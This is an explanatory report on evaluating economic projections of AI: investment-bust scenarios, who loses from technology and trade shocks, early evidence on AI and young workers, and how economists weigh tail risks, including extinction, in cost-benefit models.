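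*Financing the AI boom* (2026), a more reassuring bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, judged in January that the risks to the economy and the financial system looked moderate, provided AI companies met high earnings expectations. Most of the 2026 borrowing came after that.

In the survey for the November report, 87 percent of respondents, who work in financial markets, named AI as a risk, up from 50 percent in the spring. The next most common worry, at 52 percent, was a general fall in the prices of risky assets.

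The spring survey, described in the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* (2026), asked only 20 market contacts which shocks would do the most harm if they happened in the next 12 to 18 months. It didn't ask how likely the shocks were, so the 87 percent isn't a forecast of a crash. The figure also mixes several dangers, because the autumn answers about AI covered cyberattacks as well as share prices and debt.

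### The IMF's three AI scenarios

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) published three AI scenarios with its October 2026 forecasts, in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). Its main forecast is for world growth of 3.1 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027, and it assumes that the boom in demand for AI moderates, as Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, reports. The scenarios, as 凤凰网 describes them, are:

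| Scenario | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steady gains | Wide use of AI raises productivity | Strong growth with inflation under control |
| Supply bottlenecks | AI delivers, but chipmakers and other suppliers can't keep up | Higher inflation and interest rates and weaker growth at first, with the productivity gains arriving later |
| Bust | AI falls short, or AI companies earn much less than expected, and investors lose confidence | US investment, Asian exports, share prices and the dollar all fall |

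The bust lowers world growth in 2028 by up to 1.3 percentage points and hurts both rich and poor countries. If growth would otherwise have been about 3.4 percent, the rate forecast for 2027, the bust could cut it to about 2.1 percent. The IMF stresses that the bust is not a forecast and doesn't say which of its three scenarios is most likely.

Countries that supply AI hardware have the most to lose from an investment bust because they have gained the most from the boom. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the IMF raised its forecasts for countries including South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand. South Korea's exports in September were more than 80 percent higher than a year before. *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy* (AFP, 2026) reports that world trade grew by 8.3 percent between 2023 and 2025,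 and that the IMF's chief economist thinks it would have grown by about 4.6 percent without AI-related products.

The IMF has also published milder figures that are easy to confuse with the 1.3 points. AFP reports a projection that a decline in AI investment could leave world GDP 0.4 percent lower by 2028. That is a change in the level of GDP, whereas the 1.3 points come off a single year's growth. The IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) also describes an October 2025 scenario in which a moderate fall in AI shares and tighter credit take 0.4 percent off world growth.

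These losses are measured from a path that includes the AI boom, so they don't show that the world would end up poorer than it would have been without AI. Much of a bust removes what the boom had added. Output falls below its level without AI only if the bust does further damage, for instance by bankrupting lenders or leaving workers with skills that nobody needs.

### The case for a slowdown without a recession

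Capital Economics, a research firm in London, expects AI investment to disappoint but doesn't expect a recession. *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year* (Ma, 2026) explains the reasoning of the firm's chief economic adviser, Vicky Redwood. She expects investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and then fall by about 10 percent in 2028. The slowdown would take about 0.3 percentage points off US growth, and the 2028 drop would reduce GDP by about another 0.1 percent. Falling share prices would reduce GDP by roughly a further 0.4 percent. Redwood still expects AI to raise US productivity by about 1 percent a year for several years.

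The US losses are small mainly because the United States imports so much of the equipment. Furman simulated the build-out with the Federal Reserve's main economic model, assuming that 75 percent of the extra spending goes on imports. By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre spending was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Including the rise in share prices, the boost was 0.6 percent. If the extra spending and the share-price gains both reversed, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower the year after.

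That is hard to reconcile with Van Nieuwerburgh's remark, in Columbia Business School's *Financial risk hiding inside AI boom*, that "We’d basically be in a recession right now without data centers". Furman's figure is more convincing because it subtracts imports and allows for the higher interest rates that a boom brings. Money spent on imports from Taiwan doesn't support US output. For the same reason, Redwood expects the slowdown to reduce 2027 growth by about 3 percentage points in Taiwan and about 1 in South Korea.

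EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* gives further arguments from Redwood's colleagues. Data centres take years to build, so work already under way would continue, and technology companies haven't hired many people they could now lay off. American factories make less of the equipment than they did in the dot-com boom, and banks have borrowed far less than they had before the housing crisis. The chief credit officer of Moody's Ratings has also pointed out that the largest technology companies entered the boom with plenty of cash.

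By a rough calculation, a bust that halved investment, as happened in telecoms after 2000, would stop US growth in 2027 only if households also lost about $22 trillion of share wealth. Redwood's figure for a 10 percent fall in investment, scaled up to a 50 percent fall, gives a direct loss of about 0.5 percent of GDP. The IMF expects growth of 2.3 percent that year, so household spending would have to fall by the remaining 1.8 percent of GDP. The $22 trillion assumes that households spend 2.7 cents less for each dollar of wealth they lose. The calculation ignores job losses and their effect on spending, which would deepen the bust, and any cut in interest rates, which would soften it.

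A recession would therefore probably take something more than lower investment and an ordinary fall in share prices, such as a credit crunch or a panic. The reassuring calculations are least reliable for such events. In the model Furman used, a bust is roughly a boom in reverse, but lenders can behave very differently once they have lost money. 凤凰网's *华尔街集体预警* (2026) reports that JPMorgan expects a "benign" slowdown in AI spending in 2027, while Bank of America warns that a collapse would drag down shares, consumption and jobs together. Capital Economics makes the better case for an orderly pullback, though it doesn't rule out a disorderly one.

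### What to look for in a projection

A projection of AI-led growth should include how the data centres are financed. A company that spends its own profits can wait for a return, and its shareholders bear the loss if none comes, but a company that borrows must pay interest in the meantime. At 8 percent interest, a $100 debt grows to $147 in five years if the borrower pays nothing. The larger the share of funding that comes from loans, guarantees and leases, the more important it is to include a scenario in which lenders take losses.

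It should also state how much revenue the investment needs. Redwood calculates that yearly AI revenue from outside customers would have to rise tenfold by 2030 to justify the planned spending. That means growth of 78 percent a year from 2026. If revenue took until 2035 to rise tenfold, it would grow by 29 percent a year, a high rate for almost any industry. But in 2030 it would be less than three times its 2026 level, instead of the ten times needed.

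The effect of a five-year delay on investors depends on how long their assets last. The table compares two assets that cost $100 each. Each value is what all the asset's future profits are worth today at 8 percent interest.

| Asset | Yearly profit | Value if profits start on time | Value if they start five years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway that lasts 50 years | $9.45 | $116 | $78 |
| Chips that last 6 years | $25 | $116 | $16 |

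The railway's owners lose about a fifth of their money, but the line is still there when passengers come, whereas the chips are nearly worn out or obsolete by the time anyone needs them. Real data centres fall between the two, since the buildings and power connections last much longer than the chips, and chips that earn less than planned usually still earn something. Even so, the railways' lesson that the next generation inherits what investors overpaid for applies less well to AI.

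Some warning signs would appear before 2030. *The AI Boom Is Becoming a Credit Bet* (Bazilian, 2026) lists four things yet to be proven about the build-out: that customers will use the capacity, that it will generate cash, that markets can absorb the debt, and that the sites will be connected to power. A forecaster who expects output to rise smoothly should be able to say which of these the forecast depends on, and how much growth would fall if one of them failed.

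## Find out who loses, where and for how long

An investment bust would show up in GDP, but AI could also cause losses while GDP keeps rising. A distributional shock is a large, fast loss to particular groups or places, and an average can hide it completely.

### How output can rise by a third while workers gain nothing

In the earlier tax example, AI raised output from 100 to 132 while the labour share fell from 60 to 45 percent, two figures from a scenario set published in 2026. Workers together earned 59.4 instead of 60, so owners of capital received the whole gain.

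Total labour income rises only if:

output with AI ÷ output without AI > old labour share ÷ new labour share

Here the right-hand side is 60 ÷ 45, or 1.33, so output would have to be a third higher for workers as a group to be no worse off.

Some workers do much worse than the group as a whole. In the table, jobs exposed to AI initially account for a quarter of all wages, and the people who held them lose a fifth of their pay. Both numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

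| Income | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in exposed jobs | 15 | 12 | −20% |
| Other workers | 45 | 47.4 | +5% |
| Owners of capital | 40 | 72.6 | +82% |
| Total | 100 | 132 | +32% |

Many workers also own some capital, through a pension or a house, but ownership is very unequal. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites Gini coefficients for the United States of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in listed companies. The coefficient runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything.

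The richest tenth of households hold 71 percent of wealth. If the extra capital income in the table went to households in proportion to their wealth, the richest tenth would receive about 23 of the 32.6, and the other nine tenths would share the remaining 9.5. The real split could be more unequal, because company shares are more concentrated than wealth in general.

A fall in the labour share this large is an assumption and may not happen. In the model that Growiec and colleagues use, workers keep a stable share of income as long as AI still needs people to use it, but that share collapses once AI can do every essential task. Governments can also tax the gains and redistribute them. If a projection reports only GDP, readers can't tell which of these cases it describes.

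### What forecasters expected from trade with China

Forecasts of US trade with China are a well-documented example of a small average effect hiding large losses. Before China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, the US Trade Representative asked the U.S. International Trade Commission to estimate the consequences. The Commission's *Assessment of the Economic Effects on the United States of China's Accession* (1999) estimated that the tariff cuts China was offering would change US GDP and wages by less than 0.05 percent and raise imports from China by 6.9 percent. Output would fall by 1.9 percent in footwear and leather, the worst-hit industry, and by 1.2 percent in clothing.

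US imports from China rose from about $71 billion in 1998 to $321 billion in 2007. Equitable Growth's *China trade shock* (2025) estimates that this increase eliminated 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs over seven years. That is a little over 1 percent of all US jobs, but the affected factories were clustered in a limited number of places.

The commission's estimate could be right and still not help people in a town that made furniture, because it covered only the effect of China's tariff cuts. The United States had to change almost nothing except its quotas on textiles and clothing, and most of the import surge came from China's own reforms. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) reports that output per worker in Chinese manufacturing grew by 8 percent a year from 1998 to 2007.

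It did warn that ending the quotas would hurt US clothing workers, probably after 2004, but lacked the data to estimate how many. Some critics expected worse. Scott (1999) argued in *China Can Wait* that the proposed deal would harm workers in both countries.

### What happened in the exposed places

Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared US commuting zones, areas where people both live and work, by how much their industries competed with Chinese goods. Over 2000–2019, import competition lowered the share of people with manufacturing jobs by 1.54 percentage points, more than half of the total decline. Other local jobs replaced few of those lost, so 86 percent of the loss carried through to a lower overall employment rate. The growth in imports levelled off around 2010, but the damage was still there in 2019.

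Most economists hadn't expected this because their models let workers move freely between industries and regions. In these models, if a furniture factory in North Carolina closes, its workers can take jobs in Houston or Miami, so pay falls slightly for similar workers everywhere and nobody loses much. In practice, only immigrants and US-born people aged 25 to 39 left the affected areas in noticeable numbers. Standard trade models produce only a quarter of the variation in income between areas that Autor and colleagues measured.

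*Places versus people*, a later paper by Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), followed individual workers. It found that after 2010 the exposed places more than made up for the lost manufacturing jobs. But the new jobs were mostly in lower-paid services such as shops, restaurants and schools, and they went largely to people taking their first job, many of them born abroad. On average, the former factory workers didn't recover. They tended to stay where they were, and many took lower-paid work or stopped working. A forecaster who counted only the jobs in each place would have reported a full recovery.

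This research compares more exposed places with less exposed ones, so it shows how much worse the more exposed places did, but not the effect on the whole country. AEI's *You Autor Know* argues that opponents of trade have widely misunderstood the findings. Autor, Dorn and Hanson accept that the United States as a whole probably gained a little, partly through cheaper goods. But they conclude that real incomes fell in a substantial share of commuting zones, even with a generous allowance for lower prices.

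The effects also differed between countries. Job losses were smaller in Germany and Switzerland, which sold much more to China as they bought more from it. In Japan, places that specialised in the affected industries gained jobs, because local firms could buy cheaper parts and export more. Forecasters therefore can't simply use the job losses measured in one country to project AI's effects in another.

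### NAFTA and the problem of naming the losers

The forecasts for the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which took effect in 1994, failed at a more basic task, predicting how much trade would grow. *Capturing NAFTA's Impact With Applied General Equilibrium Models* (Kehoe and Kehoe) summarised four teams' estimates that the agreement would raise welfare by the equivalent of 2 to 5 percent of GDP in Mexico and about 0.1 percent in the United States. The models behind such estimates represent each economy as a set of linked industries and predict how trade in each will change. *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models* (Kehoe, 2003) checked three prominent models and found that they had drastically underestimated the growth in trade.

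In *Predicting the Effects of NAFTA*, Shikher reports the prediction errors for two of the models, one of which had two versions. The figures show the change in trade relative to each country's GDP.

| | Predicted | Actual, 1989–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican exports | 11% to 51% | 120% |
| US exports | 3% to 8% | 39% |
| US imports | 2% to 10% | 46% |

Much else changed in those nineteen years, so NAFTA didn't cause all of the growth. A fairer test is whether the models correctly predicted which industries' trade would grow most, and they did badly on that too. *Quantitative Trade Models* (Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach, 2016) reports that predicted and actual changes were often negatively correlated, meaning that trade tended to grow less in the industries where the models predicted more growth. The paper also tests a newer, widely used model on four later trade agreements and finds an average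 correlation of zero between its predictions and what happened. The average was 0.49 for a simple rule that predicted the most growth in industries with many products the two countries had barely traded before. The models had mostly scaled up existing trade, so they missed the growth in products that were only beginning to be traded.

Forecasts of which jobs AI will affect have a similar weakness, since they usually score the tasks people do today with the tools available today. A projection could get total output about right and still be wrong about who loses. Forecasters should test several measures of exposure and show which occupations rank high on all of them.

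NAFTA's losses were also concentrated. *Looking for Local Labor Market Effects of NAFTA* (Hakobyan and McLaren, 2016) found much slower wage growth among blue-collar workers in the most affected US industries and towns. In those towns, wage growth slowed even for service workers, who didn't compete with Mexican goods.

### What losing a job costs

People who lose a job after many years with one employer usually lose more from lower pay afterward than from the time they spend looking for work. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, studied people in Pennsylvania who had spent at least six years with one employer and lost their jobs when that employer shrank in the 1980s. Five or six years later, they were earning about 25 percent less than if they had kept those jobs. The study included only people with some earnings every year, so it left out anyone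 who gave up work altogether.

Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, added up the earnings that American men lost over the twenty years after a mass layoff. The average loss was 1.4 years of previous earnings if unemployment was below 6 percent at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. For a man who had earned $60,000 a year, those losses come to $84,000 and $168,000.

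By the lower figure, a million such layoffs would cost the workers $84 billion, or about a quarter of one percent of a single year's US GDP. Because that loss would be spread over two decades, a growth forecast rounded to the nearest tenth of a point would not show it.

These estimates are for established workers, who lose more than people with little time in a job. Losses from AI could be smaller if firms shrink mostly by not replacing people who leave. They could also be larger, because a laid-off accountant whose whole occupation is shrinking can't easily find the same work at another firm. Either way, the evidence is hard to reconcile with the assumption by Hatzius and colleagues at Goldman Sachs that most displaced workers soon find work that is only slightly less productive.

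### How long wages can lag behind

Early industrial Britain is the usual example of a long wait for wages to catch up with productivity. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Profits took a growing share of income. Wages grew faster than output per worker from 1840 to 1900, but most people who had started work in 1780 had died by then.

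Other historians dispute the figures. Gregory Clark (2005), in *The Condition of the Working Class in England*, used different price data and found faster growth in real wages. Nicholas Crafts (2022), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, argued that the labour share changed little. He thought wages grew slowly mainly because productivity grew slowly and the things workers bought became more expensive relative to the things they made.

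Britain is a precedent for technology that moves income from workers to owners if Allen is right, but a poor one if Crafts is, in which case anyone worried about AI needs a different precedent. The dispute is about the average worker, though. Nobody doubts that the earnings of handloom weavers, whose work the power loom took over, fell by more than half within a generation.

### What the data show about AI and jobs

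So far, researchers have found the clearest signs of harm among people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. Between late 2022 and mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by about 6 percent, while employment of older workers in the same occupations grew. When they compared occupations within the same firm, to exclude the effects of anything that affected the whole firm, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace work rather than assist with it.

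The comparison within firms rules out the possibility that the firms hiring these young people just happened to be struggling, but not causes that affect particular occupations. Technology companies hired too many programmers during the pandemic, for example, and higher interest rates may have led many firms to cut the same kinds of junior jobs.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) reached a similar result using different data in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*. In a dataset of 285,000 firms, they compared those that had advertised for staff to bring generative AI into their operations with those that had not. Junior employment fell at the adopting firms relative to the others, mainly because they hired fewer people rather than laying more off. Early adopters may differ from other firms in other ways, but coincidence is less likely when two kinds of data point to the same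 group.

Danish evidence suggests the opposite. As noted earlier, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect larger than 2 percent on earnings or hours. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records, so they could compare what happened to the pay of chatbot users and non-users. The data are unusually good, but the main comparison is between people who already had jobs, so it is less suited to detecting graduates who weren't hired.

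A 2026 Anthropic study, *Labor Market Impacts of AI*, falls in between. Massenkoff and McCrory ranked occupations by how much of their work people actually do with Claude, and found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. But among 22- to 25-year-olds, the rate of starting new jobs in exposed occupations was about 14 percent lower than in 2022. That result was only just statistically significant, and Anthropic has an interest in the findings because it sells AI.

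AI can harm young workers even if it has little effect on employment overall. If 2 million Americans aged 22 to 25 worked in the occupations most exposed to AI and their employment fell by 13 percent, the loss would be 260,000 jobs, or 0.16 percent of US employment, which is too little to stand out in national figures. Not all of the loss would appear as unemployment, because some of those people would take other jobs or stay in education.

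The harm to people starting their careers could last. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) found that Canadian men who graduated in a typical recession initially earned about 9 percent less than they otherwise would have, and took around ten years to catch up. If AI permanently removes the junior jobs in which people learn a profession, catching up could take longer, and firms could later run short of experienced staff.

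On balance, the evidence supports a modest effect on hiring of young people in exposed jobs, but not large job losses across the workforce up to 2025. We can't conclude much from it about 2030, because most of the data predate agents that can finish a day's work unaided. Meng and Chen also showed that some of the studies that found no effect were too imprecise to detect a serious one.

### Countries on the wrong side of the boom

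World growth is an average too. The IMF expects just 32 countries to account for 95 percent of global growth in 2026, down from 54 in its April forecast, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). The United States and China account for more than three quarters of net import demand for chips and other AI equipment. The IMF forecasts that growth in emerging and developing economies more vulnerable to energy costs will slow from 4.5 percent in 2025 to 3.7 percent, and that the euro area will grow by only 1.1 percent.

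The gap was already visible in the first quarter. Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026) reports that South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand, the leading exporters of AI hardware, beat the IMF's forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while the rest of the world fell short by 0.3 points. South Korea's economy grew at an annualised rate of 7.5 percent, compared with the IMF's projection of 1.8 percent.

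The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) attributes the uneven outlook both to demand for AI and to a war that has made energy more expensive for countries that import it, so slow growth in an oil-importing country doesn't prove that AI has made it poorer. The winners' gains come from building AI, so they are weak evidence of which countries will benefit most from using it.

In the longer run, it matters who owns the AI. Growiec and colleagues allow for a country whose AI and machines belong partly to foreigners, so that some of the profit goes abroad. Suppose AI raises such a country's GDP from 100 to 110 while its workers' income falls from 60 to 55. Capital income then rises from 40 to 55. If foreign owners take half of that increase, residents have 102.5 to live on, a gain of 2.5 percent, although GDP has grown by 10 percent. If foreign owners take all of it, residents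 have 95, less than they started with.

A count of affected jobs doesn't identify the losers either. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, said in October that AI would affect around 40 percent of jobs worldwide, and called its effect on employment "a slow moving tsunami". As Fortune quotes her, the 40 percent covers jobs "either augmented or downgraded or eliminated", so it includes both a radiologist who reads scans faster and a translator left with no clients.

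### The breakdowns a projection should report

| Breakdown | What to report | The mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Income group | Median income as well as the average, with wages and capital income shown separately | Treating owners' gains as everyone's |
| Age | Hiring of people under 25, and earnings of those over 50 | Missing graduates who never get a first job |
| Occupation | Losses under several measures of exposure | Trusting one ranking to pick the losers |
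| Region | The share of residents in work, by commuting zone | Assuming that people move to where the jobs are |
| Country | Income that residents keep after payments to foreign owners | Counting profits that leave the country |
| Years to recover | When the same people earn what they would have without AI | Mistaking new arrivals' jobs for recovery |

Few forecasters have the data to fill in every row, and a falsely precise entry would be worse than a blank one. But they can work through one hard case in full, such as a 50-year-old claims handler in a town with one large insurer. If they assume this person will find similar work within a year, they should state that assumption, because the record of displaced workers gives little support for it.

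## Weigh unlikely but severe outcomes

A tail scenario, which is unlikely but would have very large consequences, could hurt almost everyone at once, whereas a town losing its largest employer has little effect on the rest of the country. Forecasters often leave tail scenarios out because a small probability barely changes the average. But the average is a poor guide to many decisions. For example, buying fire insurance is sensible even though it costs the typical homeowner more than it ever pays back.

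### A 5 percent chance of disaster

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose AI raises GDP above the no-AI baseline by 1.6 percent with a probability of 50 percent, by 8.3 percent with a probability of 35 percent, and by 32 percent with a probability of 10 percent. The gains come from a scenario set published in 2026, but the probabilities are invented. That leaves a 5 percent chance of a loss. If the loss is 20 percent of GDP, the average change is:

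0.50 × 1.6 + 0.35 × 8.3 + 0.10 × 32 − 0.05 × 20 = +5.9 percent

If the loss is 60 percent, the average is +3.9 percent. A forecaster who leaves out the loss and scales up the other probabilities gets +7.3 percent. All three averages look favorable. For comparison, US output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933, and Germany's fell by more than half at the end of the Second World War.

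Risk aversion is a preference for a sure outcome over a gamble with the same average. People have it because an extra dollar matters more to someone who has little. Economists measure it with a coefficient, which their models commonly set between 1 and 3. At 0, only the average counts. At 1, halving people's income doubles the value of an extra dollar to them, and at 3 it makes the dollar worth eight times as much.

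The certainty equivalent is the sure change that people would value the same as the gamble. At a coefficient of 3, the formula is:

certainty equivalent = 1 ÷ √(average of 1 ÷ (1 + change)²) − 1

With a 20 percent loss, the average under the root is 0.918, which gives +4.4 percent. With a 60 percent loss, the average is 1.153, which gives −6.9 percent.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | No loss | 5% chance of a 20% loss | 5% chance of a 60% loss |
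|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the plain average) | +7.3% | +5.9% | +3.9% |
| 1 | +6.9% | +5.4% | +1.8% |
| 2 | +6.6% | +4.9% | −1.6% |
| 3 | +6.3% | +4.4% | −6.9% |

In the bottom right corner, people would rather accept a guaranteed loss of 6 percent than take a gamble that gains 3.9 percent on average.

Suppose a government could remove the risk of the 60 percent loss through safety measures that cost 5 percent of GDP. If it considered only the average outcome, it should pay at most 3.1 percent and would reject the measures, but with a risk-aversion coefficient of 3 it should pay up to 12 percent and would accept them. A government relying on a forecast that omits the loss would have no reason to consider the measures.

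Raising the worst-case loss from 60 to 80 percent lowers the certainty equivalent from −6.9 to −31 percent, so the exact figure means little. Still, the gamble is worth taking at every coefficient in the table with a 20 percent loss, but not with a 60 percent loss.

### How much extinction risk would growth be worth?

GDP can't measure human extinction, because nobody would be left to earn an income. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) compares growth with extinction by valuing years of life. Americans' willingness to pay for safety suggests that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year.

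In his simplest model, advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. If a year of life is worth six times consumption, the expected loss from another year of AI is 6 percent of consumption. This is less than the 10 percent gain, so society should go ahead. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption, and society should stop once a year of life is worth ten times consumption. If the risk is 2 percent a year, the expected loss is 12 percent from the start, and society should never begin.

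How long society should run the AI depends on how averse it is to risk. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 1, it should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a coefficient of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when it would be 57 percent richer and would have accepted a 4 percent chance of extinction.

Jones also built a model in which society faces the risk only once, when it adopts the AI. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting in this model, where consumption grows by 2 percent a year without AI. The 3.5 percent column uses Jones's formula with a smaller gain, equal to Goldman Sachs's 1.5 percentage points a year but lasting forever.

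| Coefficient | Growth of 3.5% | Growth of 10% | Growth of 10%, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 9.5% | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

At a coefficient of 2 or 3, even unlimited consumption justifies only a small risk, because well-being in the model has a maximum. At a coefficient of 2, the average American already has six sevenths of that maximum, so no amount of extra consumption can add much.

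In the model, longer lives affect how much extinction risk is worth accepting far more than extra consumption does. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and years of life are also what people would lose to extinction. The best argument for accepting some risk is therefore medical progress, which a projection of GDP alone mostly leaves out.

Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the highest acceptable risk. If AI brings unlimited consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, the highest acceptable risk at a coefficient of 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because a longer future is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the highest acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because all those future people would live longer too.

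Jones acknowledges that his model treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, though many people would consider it worse. He also notes that the model leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Both limits make the model overestimate how much risk is acceptable.

### Going slowly while the danger is unknown

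*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models the choice to wait before adopting a new technology. Each industry can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have a disastrous use, and if it does, some industries won't be able to switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

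In their example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20 percent. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive and does damage worth one to five times the output of the industries affected. Half of the industries that have switched to the new technology cannot switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming has fallen to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. The best plan is to start with the industries where a disaster would do the least harm and add others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth.

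If the technology adds 1.8 points to growth, full adoption should take almost 60 years. When the potential damage is large, faster growth is a reason to adopt more slowly, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. A short delay also forgoes relatively little of the benefit when most of it lies far in the future. If the damage is smaller than what the industry produces with the new technology, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

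The planner in this model has no risk aversion and is cautious only because of the chance of getting stuck. Private companies move too fast because they bear only part of the damage.

The weak point in Acemoglu and Lensman's argument is the assumption that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many industries use the technology. Gans (2024) shows that if people discover harms mainly by using AI, faster adoption can be better, especially where they can reverse it. Which assumption fits depends on the harm. A bank learns about AI-written fraud by encountering it and can change its procedures afterwards, but a country that has handed its power grid to an unreliable system might learn too late. This difference favours another of Acemoglu and Lensman's proposals, to hold back only the industries with the greatest potential for harm and let the rest choose freely.

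### Can an extreme risk swamp everything else?

The worked example has one bad outcome, but real risks vary in size, and it isn't obvious which ones a planner can ignore. Economists debated this question over climate change. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) distinguishes between thin and fat tails. With a thin tail, the probability of a disaster falls so quickly with its size that a planner can ignore everything beyond some size. With a fat tail, the probability falls more slowly, and the worst cases can dominate the result.

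In a simplified example with a coefficient of 3, each further halving of income does four times as much harm to well-being as the one before. If each halving is a tenth as likely as the one before, its contribution to the expected harm is 0.4 times the previous one, so the total is finite. If each halving is a third as likely, its contribution is 1.33 times the previous one, and the total has no limit. Cost-benefit analysis would then justify paying almost anything to avoid the risk.

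Weitzman argued that past experience contains too few extreme events for us to estimate how likely they are. Forecasters should therefore assign them more probability, which gives the distribution fatter tails. He avoided an infinite answer by putting a very large but finite value on the survival of civilisation. The policy advice depends heavily on that value, which nobody knows how to set.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that Weitzman's infinite result needs special assumptions. Either the tail has to be very fat or people have to be extremely averse to risk, and in both cases the harm has to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. If harm did grow without limit, the world would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, and real societies don't behave that way. Nordhaus also looked at past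 collapses in consumption and found that the tail wasn't fat enough to produce Weitzman's result.

He added that people should consider a terrible outcome in a decision only if their choice could change it. For example, if nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they would be irrelevant to choosing an asteroid policy.

Nordhaus has the stronger argument about infinite losses. But his historical evidence is less reassuring for AI than for familiar disasters, because past collapses came from wars and depressions and can't show what a new technology might do. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he cared much more about the basic ideas than the technical details, and the basic idea still holds despite Nordhaus's objection. Anyone who ignores outcomes beyond a certain size should check that including them wouldn't change the decision.

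Nordhaus illustrates a simple way to do this with building rules near an earthquake fault. A planner works out the safe distance from the fault for an earthquake that comes once in 100 years, then once in 1,000 years, then once in 10,000. If the distance stops changing much, the planner doesn't need to consider rarer earthquakes. A finance ministry could test its reserves the same way, against output losses of 10, 20 and 40 percent.

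### The Dallas Fed's chart and the Federal Reserve's worry

In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, Wynne and Derr, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, chart US GDP per person from 1870 and extend it to 2050 under four scenarios, including human extinction. One scenario continues the historical growth rate of 1.9 percent a year, and another raises that rate by 0.3 percentage points for a decade. The other two show a "singularity", in which AI surpasses human intelligence and changes the economy rapidly and unpredictably. In the benign version GDP per person rises steeply as scarcity ends, and in the other it drops to zero as humanity dies out.

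Wynne and Derr called both singularity lines hypothetical and saw little evidence for giving either much weight. They stressed that the views were their own, not the Federal Reserve's. Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, objected that neither line came from a model or even a spreadsheet. He is right that the shapes carry no information, but the chart is balanced in showing both a terrible extreme and a wonderful one.

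Its bigger fault is that it shows nothing between extinction and normal growth, as in O'Neill and colleagues' chart. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* reports that Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank noticed a missing case, in which the AI bubble deflates and productivity hardly improves. The chart also omits severe losses that people survive, such as the 20 or 60 percent losses in the worked example, even though governments can do a lot to prepare for them.

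An attack on infrastructure could cause such a loss. In a November 2026 speech describing three AI scenarios from the Federal Reserve's staff, Kevin Warsh said that AI "empowers all, including bad actors". Pringle (2026) reports in *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* that he was thinking especially of critical infrastructure. But none of the three scenarios, which Stan (2026) describes in *Kevin Warsh says Fed staff are modelling AI from boom to slowdown*, includes an attack. The worst is a slowdown after AI disappoints investors, though Warsh said that many other outcomes were possible.

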